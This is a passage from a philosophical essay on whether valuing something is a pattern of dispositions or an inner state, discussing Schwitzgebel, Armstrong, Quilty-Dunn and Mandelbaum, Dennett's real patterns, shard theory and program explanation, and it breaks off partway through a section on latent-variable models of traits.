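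Schwitzgebel next asks how many desires you have. He jokingly answers 4,628,414, since no number could be right. The same goes for values. Marta values honesty, accuracy in references and frankness with patients, but it would be foolish to ask whether that makes one value or three. Beliefs also multiply quickly. Someone who believes that there are eight planets seems also to believe that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten and fewer than 127. If each belief needs its own representation, the mind must store an enormous number of them. If it stores only a few and works out the others when needed, there must be a sharp line between the stored ones and the rest, and Schwitzgebel sees no way to find it.

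*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025) returns to this problem. It argues against a strong view, which it associates with the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Eric Mandelbaum, that believing something ordinarily requires a representation with that very content. *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023) adds the problem of saying which representation governs a particular act. When Marta refuses to write "punctual", the cause could be a representation of honesty as valuable, or of accuracy in references, or of fairness to the next employer. The dispositional account doesn't require choosing among these, because many descriptions can fit her profile, just as many can fit one complicated shape.

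This argument works well against anyone who posits one inner item for every true ascription, but less well against a modest state account of values. One can say endlessly many true things about the number of planets, but most people value fairly few things. A state theorist could say that Marta has one basic commitment to honesty and derives the rest from it as she needs to. The theorist would still need some evidence for which commitments are basic.

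The last argument is that we attribute values and beliefs according to dispositions, whatever mechanism lies underneath. Schwitzgebel imagines aliens from Beta Hydri who happily trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They plan ways to get more of it, imagine the praise they will receive at home, and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. We would readily say that they value molybdenum over gold, though we would know nothing about how their minds work, or even whether they were solid balsa wood. He also imagines Andi, in whose head a future brain scanner finds a stored sentence saying that giraffes are born six feet tall. Andi would guess three feet if asked, and would be astonished if a zookeeper told her the truth. Most of us would deny that she believes what the sentence says.

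A state theorist can reply that any creature with so rich and stable a profile would have to represent molybdenum as valuable somehow, in wood or otherwise. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply. If a theory ties the inner state so closely to the dispositions that the two can't differ much, he proposes to take the cases where they differ as much as the theory allows and ask which way of classifying those cases serves us better. He expects the profile to serve us better, because we ascribe attitudes in order to predict, praise and blame one another. So the argument depends on what we want to use the word "value" for. He acknowledges this, and in 2002 he compared asking what belief really is to asking whether the ace is really the highest card, regardless of the game.

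### Feeling as well as judging

Schwitzgebel takes care to give the aliens feelings, so his view is much broader than the claim that values are regularities in appropriateness judgments alone. Suppose Henrik always knows what a good husband should do, and does it. He remembers anniversaries, turns down a job abroad and condemns affairs. But he would be relieved if his wife left him. Every judgment he voices or acts on is right, so on the narrower claim he values his marriage. On Schwitzgebel's account, he is at best a mixed case, because he lacks a large part of the profile.

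Schwitzgebel calls an account of attitudes "intellectualist" if it is based only on what a person would endorse, and "behaviorist" if it is based only on outward conduct. He calls his own "liberal" because it gives private feelings and habits of thought as much weight as either. He objects to intellectualism partly on moral grounds, because a man who treats women as stupid and enjoys his friends' failures could use it to comfort himself that his opinions are egalitarian and generous. Schwitzgebel uses the word "wraith" for a sincere thought that comes with hardly any of the dispositions that would make it the person's attitude, as may happen when someone tells himself that a human life is worth more than any sum of money and feels moved.

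Feelings also help with cases in which there is nothing to do. *Whimsical Desires* (2007) argues that wanting something need not involve any disposition to act, and supports this with wishes that no action could help to fulfill. Similarly, a woman may value a summer she spent with her grandfather, though she can't do anything to promote or protect it. An account limited to behavior would have trouble explaining this, but the liberal account also counts the fact that she smiles when she thinks of that summer and would be sad to find she had misremembered it.

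### Lapses and counterevidence

All these dispositions hold only when other things are equal, and the view may rely too heavily on that condition. A wine glass packed in foam can survive a fall, but it is still fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks its fragility. We therefore can't define a fragile glass as one that would break if dropped, unless we add that nothing interferes. This addition is fairly harmless for glass, because we can explain how foam absorbs a shock without mentioning fragility.

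It is harder to tell when a value is masked. Suppose that Marta sees a friend's husband kissing another woman, and when the friend asks about it, Marta says she saw nothing. Perhaps pity masked her honesty, or perhaps she values honesty less than people thought. It seems we must already know that she values honesty before we can call the lie a lapse, but her dispositions were supposed to tell us that. And if we can excuse any lie this way, Piotr's friends could say that he values honesty too, and that his love of money masks it whenever nobody is checking. Ashwell (2014) is somewhat hopeful about dispositional accounts of desire, because recent work on dispositions may undermine assumptions behind the objections to them. But a better general theory of masks would not by itself distinguish Marta's lie from Piotr's.

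In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a related problem for the view that a man means addition by "plus" because he is disposed to answer with the sum. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If the man regularly forgets to carry, he will say that 57 plus 68 is 115. That answer belongs to his dispositions as much as his correct answers do, so if his dispositions fixed what he meant, he would mean some odd function for which 115 is right, and he would never have made a mistake. We could say that his meaning depends on what he would answer under ideal conditions, but it is hard to say which conditions are ideal except by picking the ones in which he gives the sum.

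The same problem arises for values. If Marta tells small lies whenever she is tired, as reliably as she tells the truth when she is rested, her acts fit "values honesty, but lapses when tired" and "values honesty except when tired" equally well. Her lies count as failures only under the first description.

Schwitzgebel offers no general rule for telling excuses from real lapses. He thinks it adds nothing to say that an excused lapse stays contained, because "other things being equal" already meant that, and we also have to judge how much the lapse matters to us. He adds that scientific generalizations have the same problem. Rivers erode the outside bank at a bend unless the river is frozen, the bank is concrete, or someone has installed a huge fan, and no geologist can complete the list of exceptions.

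The comparison with rivers is only partly reassuring, since a geologist can explain why ice stops erosion. Schwitzgebel can better answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that a profile includes many dispositions. After lying when she was tired, Marta feels uneasy the next morning. She corrects what she said and starts leaving difficult emails until she has slept. Piotr feels only relief after cheating on his form and plans to do it again. We can see this difference without knowing in advance who values honesty. The account would be circular if it had to judge each act by itself, but we can use the rest of a person's dispositions to decide whether one act was a lapse.

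He can also explain why a lapse is an error. Stereotypes, in his view, capture how we think people ought to think and feel as well as how they usually do, and we press one another to live up to them. Marta's tired lies are errors by the standard for valuing honesty, which other people share and which her own dispositions didn't create. This partly answers Kripke, but it doesn't explain why we should measure her against that standard when "honesty except when tired" fits her acts more exactly. Her regret is one reason to do so. If the lies stopped bothering her, Schwitzgebel would have to say that she was becoming a mixed case. A state theorist could insist that she might still value honesty and merely have grown used to failing at it. On the dispositional account, once she has lost enough of the profile, there is no hidden fact of that kind, which is a defect only for those who thought there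 was one.

### Are values like beliefs or like traits?

Moore and Botterill think that adding "other things being equal" can't save the account, at least for beliefs, because what someone does because of a belief depends on everything else in her mind. Most people who think a cup contains hemlock won't drink from it, but Socrates did. A person who believes that it is 6:30 in the morning may leap out of bed if she has a train to catch, or pull up the covers if she hasn't. The belief that Napoleon died on St. Helena hardly inclines most people to do anything. Moore and Botterill conclude that beliefs don't have stereotypes, and that examples like beer in the fridge seem to have one because so many people share the same preferences about beer.

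Schwitzgebel could answer that even the belief about Napoleon comes with felt and cognitive dispositions, such as surprise at a claim that he died in Paris. That helps a little, but Moore and Botterill can ask how surprised someone who didn't care about history would be. They seem right that a list of dispositions for a belief would go on forever, with a new clause for every combination of circumstances and desires.

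Moore and Botterill also set limits on the argument. They say that traits such as greed or a short temper do have stereotypes, because they show in definite ways. Beliefs, they write, "are not attitudes, they are information", and how people act on information depends on their attitudes. One of Schwitzgebel's examples is a man who believes he is God's gift to women. Moore and Botterill reply that this man has an attitude, not a belief.

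Valuing honesty looks much more like an attitude or a trait than like a piece of information. Other concerns also affect what a person does, and Marta praised the haircut out of concern for her friend's feelings. But her honesty still inclined her toward the truth, so she might have looked first for something both true and kind to say. The belief that it is 6:30 inclines her toward something only in combination with what she wants. So a critic who accepts Moore and Botterill's argument about beliefs can still accept Schwitzgebel's account of values.

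Moore and Botterill's argument is also a problem for one version of the state account. If Marta's value were a belief that there is good reason to be honest, and beliefs are only information, she could hold the belief without being motivated by it. A state theorist who agrees with them would have to add something that motivates her, such as a desire, or explain how this belief differs from all others.

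## The view that a value is an inner state behind the pattern

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), the Australian philosopher David Armstrong rejected Ryle's account of what it means to call a glass brittle. He thought that calling it brittle implies that something about how it is made would be responsible for its shattering, even if we don't know what. He identified the brittleness with this underlying state, which for glass is how its molecules are arranged. If the same holds for people, Marta's disposition to refuse to write "punctual" is a real state of Marta, and it can cause her to refuse.

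### A disposition as the state that produces it

*Truthmaking vs Physicalism* (Mellor 2015) explains what Armstrong gained by this. Mellor walks to his favorite pub because he wants lunch there and believes it is open, and this desire and belief certainly seem to cause him to go. Ryle could not say that they do, since he denied that dispositions are states. Armstrong could, because he defined a mental state as one "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour". He added, as a separate hypothesis, that these states are brain states. Mellor compares the two steps to defining a heart as whatever pumps the blood and then having to look inside the body to find which part does that.

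The same two steps could apply to values. Valuing honesty would be whatever state in Marta produces her honest verdicts, her unease after misleading someone and the rest of her profile, and scientists would have to find out what that state is. This would also ease the worry that a value can't cause anything if it is only a set of tendencies. On Armstrong's view, the value still causes each refusal, because having the tendencies and being in the underlying state are the same fact described in two ways.

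Alston, in *Dispositions and Occurrences*, accepts that a disposition can be identical to an underlying state, but rejects Armstrong's reason for thinking so, which is that ascribing a disposition entails that such a state exists. Alston replies that a particle with no parts would still react to things in regular ways, although it has no inner structure to explain this. He instead asks whether the disposition and the underlying state would ever contribute differently to what happens. A window pane's crystal structure and its tendency to break never do, so he counts them as one state.

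He supports this with the example of a belief that a plane leaves for Paris at 11:30. A woman who believes this would board the plane if she wanted above all to get to Paris and knew no other way. She would try to plant a bomb on it if she wanted above all to stop flights to Paris and thought a bomb would do it. Such conditionals are endless, and it would be absurd to suppose that she acquired a new state for each of them when she read the timetable.

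Mellor and Paterson both doubt the identity. According to Mellor, the brain state that a belief depends on at a given moment varies with what else is going on in the brain, so no brain state can simply be the belief. He suggests that having a belief depends on the brain in the way that water's being liquid or vapor depends on its temperature and pressure. Paterson (2021) argues that a disposition with several underlying bases is a problem even for someone who identifies only particular dispositions with particular states. For example, Marta might have two separate states, each enough to make her refuse to write "punctual", and her disposition to refuse can't be identical to both.

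Even if Armstrong is right, the state behind Marta's verdicts may not represent anything, just as the molecules in a glass don't. It could be a set of connections in her brain that makes her refuse certain requests without representing honesty as valuable. Schwitzgebel was willing in 2002 to identify believing something with an underlying state, provided that the laws of nature guarantee that the state comes with the right profile. A state theorist therefore needs a further argument that the cause is a representation.

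### Why the cause might be a representation

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) make such an argument about belief in *Against dispositionalism*, aimed mainly at Schwitzgebel. They think a belief is a relation to a mental representation that has parts, much as a sentence has words. They first ask how a disposition could cause anything. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, so the fragility alone is not enough. If the dispositionalist says that the underlying state is the cause, they ask what kind of state it is. They think it can't be neural, because researchers have found no brain area or kind of brain state that regularly accompanies a given belief. If it is psychological, the obvious candidates are representations, and then it is unclear what remains of dispositionalism. The dispositionalist could deny that beliefs cause anything, but inference seems to be a process in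 which two beliefs cause a third.

The neural part of this argument is too quick, because Armstrong and Alston need only some underlying state in each person, and that state could differ from one believer to the next. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also make a concession that matters more for values than for beliefs. They agree that knowing someone is conscientious helps us understand why she has no credit card debt and predict that she won't have a sink full of dirty dishes. They deny only that her conscientiousness is one of the mental items that interact to produce her behavior. A pattern theorist who thinks of honesty as a trait could settle for that, although Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect that a fuller theory of traits would also reduce them to inner structures.

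Their reply on mixed cases starts from the idea that people store beliefs in separate groups, or fragments, which may contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that the railroad ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. He presumably never thought of all three at once. Similarly, a person with an implicit racial bias has both an egalitarian belief and a racist one. She draws on the first when she speaks and consciously plans, while the second affects what she does without thinking, such as crossing the street to avoid someone. Colm, the math teacher, would be another example.

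Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think experiments could show which beliefs a person stores, and so answer Schwitzgebel's questions about the planets. A person should normally take longer to agree with a claim she has to work out than with one she has stored. They admit that speed alone doesn't show whether a belief is stored, since a person can take longer to recall an old password than to work out something she has never considered.

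### The psychological evidence

Some of their evidence concerns the form in which people represent things. In an experiment from the 1950s, people sorted cards faster and with fewer mistakes when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the non-diamonds and non-hearts, although both instructions describe the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the negations in the second instruction, since a person who sees a spade has to translate it into "non-diamond and non-heart" before she can act. A dispositionalist who says that the second group was disposed to sort slowly only restates the result.

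In another experiment, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and the experimenters then showed them a 3 too briefly to be noticed. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but showing them an 8 first did not make them quicker to respond to a 3. If they had merely learned to associate the two numbers, we would expect the effect in both directions. It looks as though their minds applied a rule of inference to the form of the sentence.

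Other evidence concerns how people's attitudes change. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had participants turn knobs, a task designed to be pointless and dull. They then paid the participants either $1 or $20 to tell people waiting outside that it had been fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation, the participants paid $1 believed that they were good people and also that they had lied for almost nothing. This conflict was unpleasant, and they got rid of it, without noticing, by coming to think that the task had been fun. Those paid $20 had a good reason to lie, so they could go on thinking that it was boring.

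In related experiments, people rank a set of things, such as twelve record albums, and then choose between two that they ranked next to each other. When they rank the albums again, the chosen one has usually moved up and the other down. This happens among people who have forgotten their first ranking, and the effect is especially large in patients with amnesia. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude that an unconscious process has changed the attitude. But people may have slightly preferred one album all along and put the two in nearly random order the first time. The choice would then reveal the preference, and the second ranking would tend to agree with it, especially if they could not remember the first ranking and repeat it.

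Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also cite the "sleeper effect". A reader sees a false story about a politician in a newspaper she distrusts, and rejects it at once. Over time she forgets where the story came from and becomes more inclined to believe it. They ask how a disposition could grow stronger if she never exercises it. If the story is instead a stored representation, they argue, it could easily lose its link to her memory of the source.

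A pattern theorist can accept all these findings and say that representations explain how people come to have their profiles. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that we should identify beliefs with whatever best explains those profiles. That is a good rule for a science of the mind, but they concede that any respectable version of their view "makes a hash of our intuitions about belief ascription". Schwitzgebel wants to explain what people ascribe to each other when they ascribe beliefs, so he has little reason to adopt the rule.

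### From belief to valuing

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum assume that a theory of belief will fit the other attitudes too. Whether it fits valuing depends on what kind of state valuing is. If Marta's value is a belief that there is good reason to be honest, their whole case applies, because she can use the belief as a premise, it can be true or false, and it can conflict with her other beliefs. If her value is more like a desire, the arguments from truth and inference no longer apply directly, but the argument from shared content still applies. Marta can believe that the patient understands his scan, doubt it, or want it to be so, and a representation shared by all three attitudes would explain how.

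Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment is the most relevant of the findings because it changed how much people liked something. The change also seems to depend on a value, since someone who didn't mind lying for a dollar would have had no conflict to remove. If the explanation is right, people's concern about being good changed their attitudes without their knowing it, which fits the idea that an inner state caused the change. But a pattern theorist also expects a person who values honesty to feel uneasy after a pointless lie, and can treat the change in attitude as one way people deal with that unease.

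Schwitzgebel admits that the choice between accounts depends partly on what we want the concept for. Jahn and Beck see an added difficulty with valuing, because what we want from a concept depends on what we value. For example, one advantage of the pattern account is that it encourages people to examine how they live before they claim a value. A woman might adopt the account because she thinks she values self-examination, then apply it to herself and find that she has hardly any of the dispositions that go with valuing self-examination. She would then lose her reason for adopting the account.

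### Barak at three stages

In Jahn and Beck's story, Barak becomes depressed and eventually does little to show that he values his partnership with Abby, though he still says he does. A middle stage of the story shows how the two accounts use the same facts. Barak has begun to forget what Abby needs, and her good and bad news affects him less. They talk several times about how much he has changed. He tells her that he still values the partnership, and they are confident that they can get through this. His willingness to have these conversations is one of the dispositions he still has.

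| Stage | Pattern account | State account |
|---|---|---|
| Before his troubles, with all the typical dispositions | He values the partnership, because he has the dispositions. | He values it. The dispositions are evidence of the inner state. |
| During the conversations, with several dispositions weak or gone | There is no clear answer. It depends on how much of the profile is enough, or on whether valuing comes in degrees. | He most likely values it. His word and his remaining dispositions are both evidence. |
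| In deep depression, with almost none of them | He no longer values it. | He may well still value it, and his sincere word is evidence that he does. |

Valuing might require both the inner state and the dispositions. Jahn and Beck point out that this view would not satisfy people who think Barak still values his partnership at the last stage, because by then he lacks the dispositions.

The reply that depression only masks Barak's dispositions deserves more attention than Jahn and Beck give it. Imagine two equally depressed versions of him who act, feel and speak in the same way. Each takes a drug that cures the depression. The first Barak wakes up caring about Abby as he used to. The second wakes up cheerful, but thinks of her as a pleasant woman he happens to live with and would have to fall in love with her again. Something must have survived in the first Barak that did not in the second.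 Armstrong would say that the surviving state is the disposition to care for her, which the illness had only kept from showing.

Jahn and Beck define dispositions so that neither Barak has the relevant ones while he is ill, because they want the pattern account to track how people act when it matters. Abby may need to know how Barak will act while he is ill if she is deciding whether she can rely on him this month, but to decide whether to wait for him to recover, she needs to know which Barak she lives with. A pattern theorist can tell the two apart by considering what each would do when well, and would then agree with the state theorist that the first Barak still values the partnership. They would still disagree about why, since what survived in him might be a representation of the partnership as valuable or many habits that the illness had suspended.

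### What the state might be

The state account leaves open what kind of state a value is, and two recent proposals are more specific. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman treat values as policies of attention. They say that having a value means looking for certain things when making a certain kind of choice, and doing so because choosing that way is part of how one wants to live. Looking for the cheapest flight usually doesn't count, since it is only a means to saving money. The researchers wanted to collect people's values to train AI models, and thought a description of what someone attends to would be more informative than a word like "honesty", which people with very different concerns can all endorse.

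When Marta writes a reference, she may pay attention to whether the next employer will rely on what she says. Piotr pays attention to the chance of an audit when he fills in his tax form. They could give the same verdicts for years, but given their policies, we would expect different answers on a form that nobody can check. If Marta looks for someone who could suffer a loss and finds no one, her policy would also explain why she praises the haircut so easily.

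It is less clear that a policy of attention is an inner state in the state account's sense. Jahn and Beck's profile already includes dispositions to give weight to certain considerations, so a pattern theorist can accept the proposal and say that it describes the most informative part of the pattern. The policy fits the state account only if something stored in Marta directs her attention. That state would then come before the verdict and help to cause it, though it might represent what to look for without representing honesty as valuable.

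Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give a more definitely causal account in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). They call a value a "shard", meaning a group of computations in the brain that formed through similar rewards and that influence decisions in certain contexts. In their example, a baby tastes juice, and the reward strengthens whatever was going on in her brain just before, such as an impulse to grab the pouch in front of her. At first this is hardly more than a reflex. As she learns how the world works, it can also affect her plans, so that she heads for the place where the juice is. It now steers her toward juice from many starting points, and Pope and Turner are willing to call it a value.

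A shard is a cause, since it consists of computations that change what a person decides. Its influence also depends on context and is greatest in situations like those in which it formed. Pope and Turner use this to explain why people care more about a stranger in trouble in front of them than about one far away. If they are right, a change in someone's verdicts between contexts is no evidence that she lacks an inner value. Marta might have a real shard that is active when she fills in forms or talks to doctors but almost inactive at the poker table.

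This separates the idea that a value is an inner cause from the idea that it operates in every situation. It also makes the state account harder to distinguish from its rival. Marta's habits about forms, references and doctors could be three shards instead of one, and nothing in the definition of a shard requires it to represent honesty as valuable. Pope and Turner's theory is also a hypothesis about how brains learn, and neuroscientists could reject its assumptions about reward and prediction. It does at least specify a kind of thing to look for in a brain or an artificial network.

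### What the state account costs

Anyone who says that a value is an inner state is committed to a claim about how the mind works, which could turn out to be false. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation of mixed cases requires separate stores of representations that different systems can access. Schwitzgebel objects that this does not hold up against the evidence.

Jahn and Beck give an example from economics that involves an even stronger commitment to inner states. Economists often measure how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, but people's choices are inconsistent and depend on circumstances that shouldn't matter. Some economists therefore try to work out the "purified" preferences behind those choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that this makes sense only if each person contains an inner rational agent with perfectly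 consistent preferences and a psychological shell that distorts them. They found no support in psychology for such an agent. Johanna Thoma replied in 2021 that economists can start from a person's more basic desires, which may be too vague to yield a consistent ranking. Jahn and Beck think her version still relies on inner states, but it doesn't need the perfectly rational agent. A state theorist who thinks Marta's real values lie beneath her inconsistent conduct would do well to follow Thoma, because the state account doesn't require the states to be consistent.

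If a mind contains many representations, the state theorist also has to say which of them is the value. Suppose one of Marta's states represents honesty as precious, and she draws on it when she talks about how to live. Another represents honesty as a luxury for people with secure jobs, and it affects her when her own job is at risk. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow contradictory beliefs, so they could say that she has both attitudes. But then the answer to whether she values honesty is "yes and no", which is close to what Schwitzgebel says about mixed cases. The theorist could instead pick whichever state affects more of her life, but then what she values depends partly on the pattern, as in Moore and Botterill's account of belief.

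The state account may also give too much weight to what people sincerely say. If Barak's word is enough to show that he values his partnership, a healthy man who has neglected his partner for twenty years could use the same excuse. A state theorist can reject that excuse, because on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's view speech draws on only some of what a person has stored, so a sincere statement is weak evidence of the states that guide the rest of his conduct. Both of the imagined Baraks would have told Abby the same thing while they were ill. She could learn which one she lived with only by seeing what came back when the depression lifted.

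## The view that a value is a real pattern, and whether patterns explain

Suppose Marta's former assistant asks a colleague why Marta wouldn't write that he was punctual, and the colleague tells him that she values honesty. On the state account, this is an ordinary causal explanation, because an earlier state inside Marta helped produce the refusal. On the pattern account, it is harder to say what the colleague has explained, because valuing honesty consists in responding honestly across many contexts, and the refusal is one of those responses. The colleague seems to have said that Marta gave an honest verdict because she gives honest verdicts.

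### The emptiness objection

Philosophers compare such explanations to a joke in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), in which examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to bring sleep, and they applaud and admit him to the profession. Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, describes two complaints about this answer. It is circular if the power is just the fact that opium regularly brings sleep. If the power is something further that lies behind this regularity, the answer is mysterious, since we know nothing about the power except the effect it is supposed to explain.

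A careless state account is as vulnerable to the charge of mystery as the pattern account is to the charge of circularity. If a state theorist says that Marta has an inner state of valuing honesty, but can tell us only that it makes her judge honestly, the theorist is in the same position as the student.

Psychologists have had the same argument about personality traits. *Evolutionary and differential psychology* complains that researchers construct traits from people's behavior and then use them to explain the same behavior. *Global traits are not vacuous*, a comment on an article by Hogan and Foster, replies that only narrow traits are circular. If Marta refuses to call an unpunctual assistant punctual, we learn nothing new about why by citing her tendency to refuse such requests. Valuing honesty is much broader. It has implications for tax forms, hospital reports and cars with failing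 clutches, some of which could turn out to be false.

Taylor also points out that most of the controversy is about general claims. "Opium reliably brings sleep because it has a dormitive virtue" sounds empty. "Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue" sounds much better, because we learn that the opium made the difference, not the room or the late hour. The colleague's remark is more like the one about Laura. The assistant learns from it that Marta wasn't acting on a grudge and would have refused anyone else with his record.

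So the remark is informative even on the pattern account, but a remark can be informative without naming a cause. If the colleague had said that Marta always refuses such requests, the assistant would have learned something and could still have asked why she refuses them.

### When a pattern is real

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offers the pattern theorist a better account of what the colleague knows. Many philosophers had assumed that beliefs are either things in the head or fictions. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position in between by comparing beliefs to centers of gravity. A center of gravity is only a mathematical point, but physicists can't easily do without it. Other points can be defined just as exactly but are useless, such as the center of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett has ever lost. He thinks beliefs are worth taking seriously because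 we predict one another so well by ascribing them. A pattern theorist can say the same about values.

Dennett takes his test for separating real patterns from imagined ones from the theory of data compression. He asks how many bits, or yes-or-no signals, it would take to send the data to someone else. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits if we send it dot by dot. If the picture shows black and white stripes with a few stray dots, we can use far fewer bits by describing the stripes and listing the strays. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

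We can apply the test to a longer record of Marta's verdicts. Suppose she has judged 200 false statements, calling each one acceptable or unacceptable, and that sender and receiver both have a numbered list of the situations. Sending the verdicts one by one takes 200 bits. Now suppose a rule gets all but k of them right. The sender can state the rule, say how many exceptions there are, and say which ones they are. The message then takes

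length of the rule + log₂ 201 + log₂ C(200, k)

bits, where C(200, k) is the number of ways to pick k situations out of 200. The middle term comes to about 8 bits, because there could be any number of exceptions from 0 to 200.

With 20 exceptions, the last term is about 90 bits. The exceptions take about 98 bits in all, so the rule shortens the message if the sender can state it in under about 102. "Reject harmful lies" has 19 characters, including spaces. At 5 bits per character, it takes 95 bits, which brings the whole message to about 193 and saves only 7. The saving grows with the record because the sender states the rule only once. For 2,000 verdicts with 200 exceptions, the same rule reduces the message to about 1,040 bits.

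If a rule gets 100 of 200 verdicts wrong, the sender needs about 196 bits to locate the exceptions and 8 to count them. That is already more than the 200 bits needed to list the verdicts directly, before the sender has stated the rule. A rule that is right half the time does no better than a coin toss, so using it saves no bits.

According to Dennett, the code has to work for any record the sender might come across, so the sender can't just name Marta's whole record "M" and send that one letter. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible records, so the names would have to be about as long as the records themselves. A fair objection is that the receiver has to know which lies are harmful. The test measures how much the rule saves for someone who already understands the situations, and a receiver who didn't would need a much longer message. Martínez, working in the same tradition, bases a criterion for real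 patterns on a similar measure, which takes into account what the receiver already has.

### Two patterns in one record

The same data can contain more than one real pattern. Marta's colleague summed up her six original verdicts by saying that she rejects a false statement when it could cause someone a loss they never agreed to risk. Her sister thinks she rejects false statements in official business. That also fits all six verdicts, since the three false statements she rejected, on the tax form, in the reference and in the medical report, were the only official ones. When Marta sells her car privately, the colleague's rule predicts that she will mention the clutch, but the sister's rule gives no reason to expect this.

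Dennett thinks a single action need not settle which of two interpretations of a person is right. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman named Ella differently but predict her behavior about equally well. Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. Even if she does, Jones may reasonably put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted whether she would order steak or lobster. If each keeps winning some of their disagreements, and neither can improve his interpretation by studying his mistakes, then on Dennett's view no deeper fact makes one of them right about what she believes.

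This is harder to accept for values than for dinner orders. If the buyer asks whether Marta cares about people who could lose money or only about official paperwork, he seems to be asking about her, not about which summary is handier. A state theorist can say that he is, because one concern may be present in her and the other absent. The pattern theorist can give a weaker answer, that the full profile contains more than verdicts. Marta may feel bad for a buyer who gets stranded, or she may feel nothing until she remembers that she signed a form. Such feelings would normally favor one reading. If they didn't, Dennett would have to say the buyer's question has no answer.

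### Patterns and the processes behind them

In a footnote, Dennett rejects the idea that patterns lack causal power. He imagines a "Free Lunch" sign in the window of a New York restaurant. The sign would draw a bigger crowd there than in Tokyo, and changing its meaning would affect the crowd more than changing its typeface. The best way to predict these effects is to consider what passers-by come to believe. According to Dennett, anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

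Prediction alone wouldn't show that a value causes a verdict, because a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing one. But Dennett also says we must be able to test for causal power by changing one thing and seeing whether another changes. The barometer fails this test because pushing its needle down doesn't bring rain. So a short description of Marta's verdicts gives us a reason to expect her next one, but we need a further test to learn whether her value causes it.

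Different processes can produce patterns that look much the same. Dennett made one set of striped pictures by printing perfect stripes and then adding random dots. He made another by scattering dots more thickly in some places than in others, then repeatedly changing small groups of dots to match the majority in each group. The second process also ended in fairly sharp stripes, although there were no perfect stripes at any stage. Fodor thought that our talk of beliefs works so well because the brain contains clear patterns partly hidden by noise, as in the first set. Dennett thinks the second set may be the better comparison. He adds that it can be rational to describe both sets as stripes even if we know which process made which.

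That advice suits someone who wants to predict Marta, but the assistant wants to know why she refused, so it could matter a great deal to him whether something in her corresponds to the clean stripes.

### Program explanation

The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe how a property can explain an effect without directly producing it. In one of their examples, water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass and broke the first bond. The boiling is still a good explanation of the crack, because at that temperature some molecule or other was bound to break a bond. They say the temperature "programs" for the crack, much as a computer program ensures that the machine will do something without itself moving any electrons.

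Pettit states the condition more exactly in *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*. A realizer of a property is whatever lower-level arrangement gives something that property, as the motions of the molecules give the water its temperature. A property programs for an effect if its actual realizer brings about the effect and any other possible realizer would have done so too.

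The pattern theorist can now say that Marta's value programs for her refusal. The colleague doesn't know whether a habit from her first job or a general conviction stopped her. By citing the value, he tells the assistant that something or other in Marta was ready to stop her. A detailed story about her first boss would leave out that she would probably have refused even with a different history.

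This requires inner causes, but pattern theorists already accept those. None of the causes has to represent honesty as valuable, so this doesn't concede the state account. But the condition is too strict for values. On the pattern account, a person can value honesty while lacking a few of the usual tendencies, and one of those could be the tendency to write honest references. Some realizers of the value would then have allowed "punctual". The pattern theorist has to weaken the condition to say that most realizers would have led to a refusal. That seems acceptable, since people also say that a man got lung cancer because he smoked, though many smokers never get it.

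Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, raise a difficulty that weakening the condition doesn't remove. They argue that program explanation works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. As philosophers usually draw this distinction, a higher-level property belongs to a whole whose parts produce the effect, as temperature belongs to the water. A higher-order property is the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. Many philosophers think dispositions are higher-order properties. On this view, to be fragile is to have some structure or other that makes a thing break when struck. If this view is right, and Bliss and Fernandez are too, program explanation fails for dispositions, which the pattern account identifies with values.

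Pettit also discusses a stronger relation, difference-making, which Christian List and Peter Menzies use to defend the causal role of the mental. A property makes a difference to an effect if its presence programs for the effect and its absence programs for the effect's absence. Suppose again that Marta's honest verdicts come from three unconnected habits. If she lost the habits about forms and doctors, most people would stop saying that she values honesty, but she would still refuse to write "punctual". The habit about references, rather than the value as a whole, made the difference to her refusal. If instead all her verdicts come from one conviction, and she has no other motive to refuse, losing that conviction would change the refusal along with the rest. On the pattern account, Marta values honesty in both cases. But how well the value explains her refusal depends on what produces the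 pattern, and program explanation leaves that open.

### Three models of a trait

Psychologists face this question whenever they summarize a person's answers to a questionnaire as a trait. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), compare two statistical models of how a trait relates to such answers. In the reflective model, the trait is the common cause of the responses:

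responseᵢ = loadingᵢ × trait + errorᵢ

The loading measures how strongly the trait affects a given response, and the error covers everything else that affects it. In one of their examples, the trait is dominance, which makes people more inclined to say that they would make good military leaders and that they try to control others. Once we hold the trait fixed, the responses no longer correlate, because nothing else connects them.

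In the formative model, the order is reversed:

trait = weight₁ × response₁ + … + weightₙ × responseₙ

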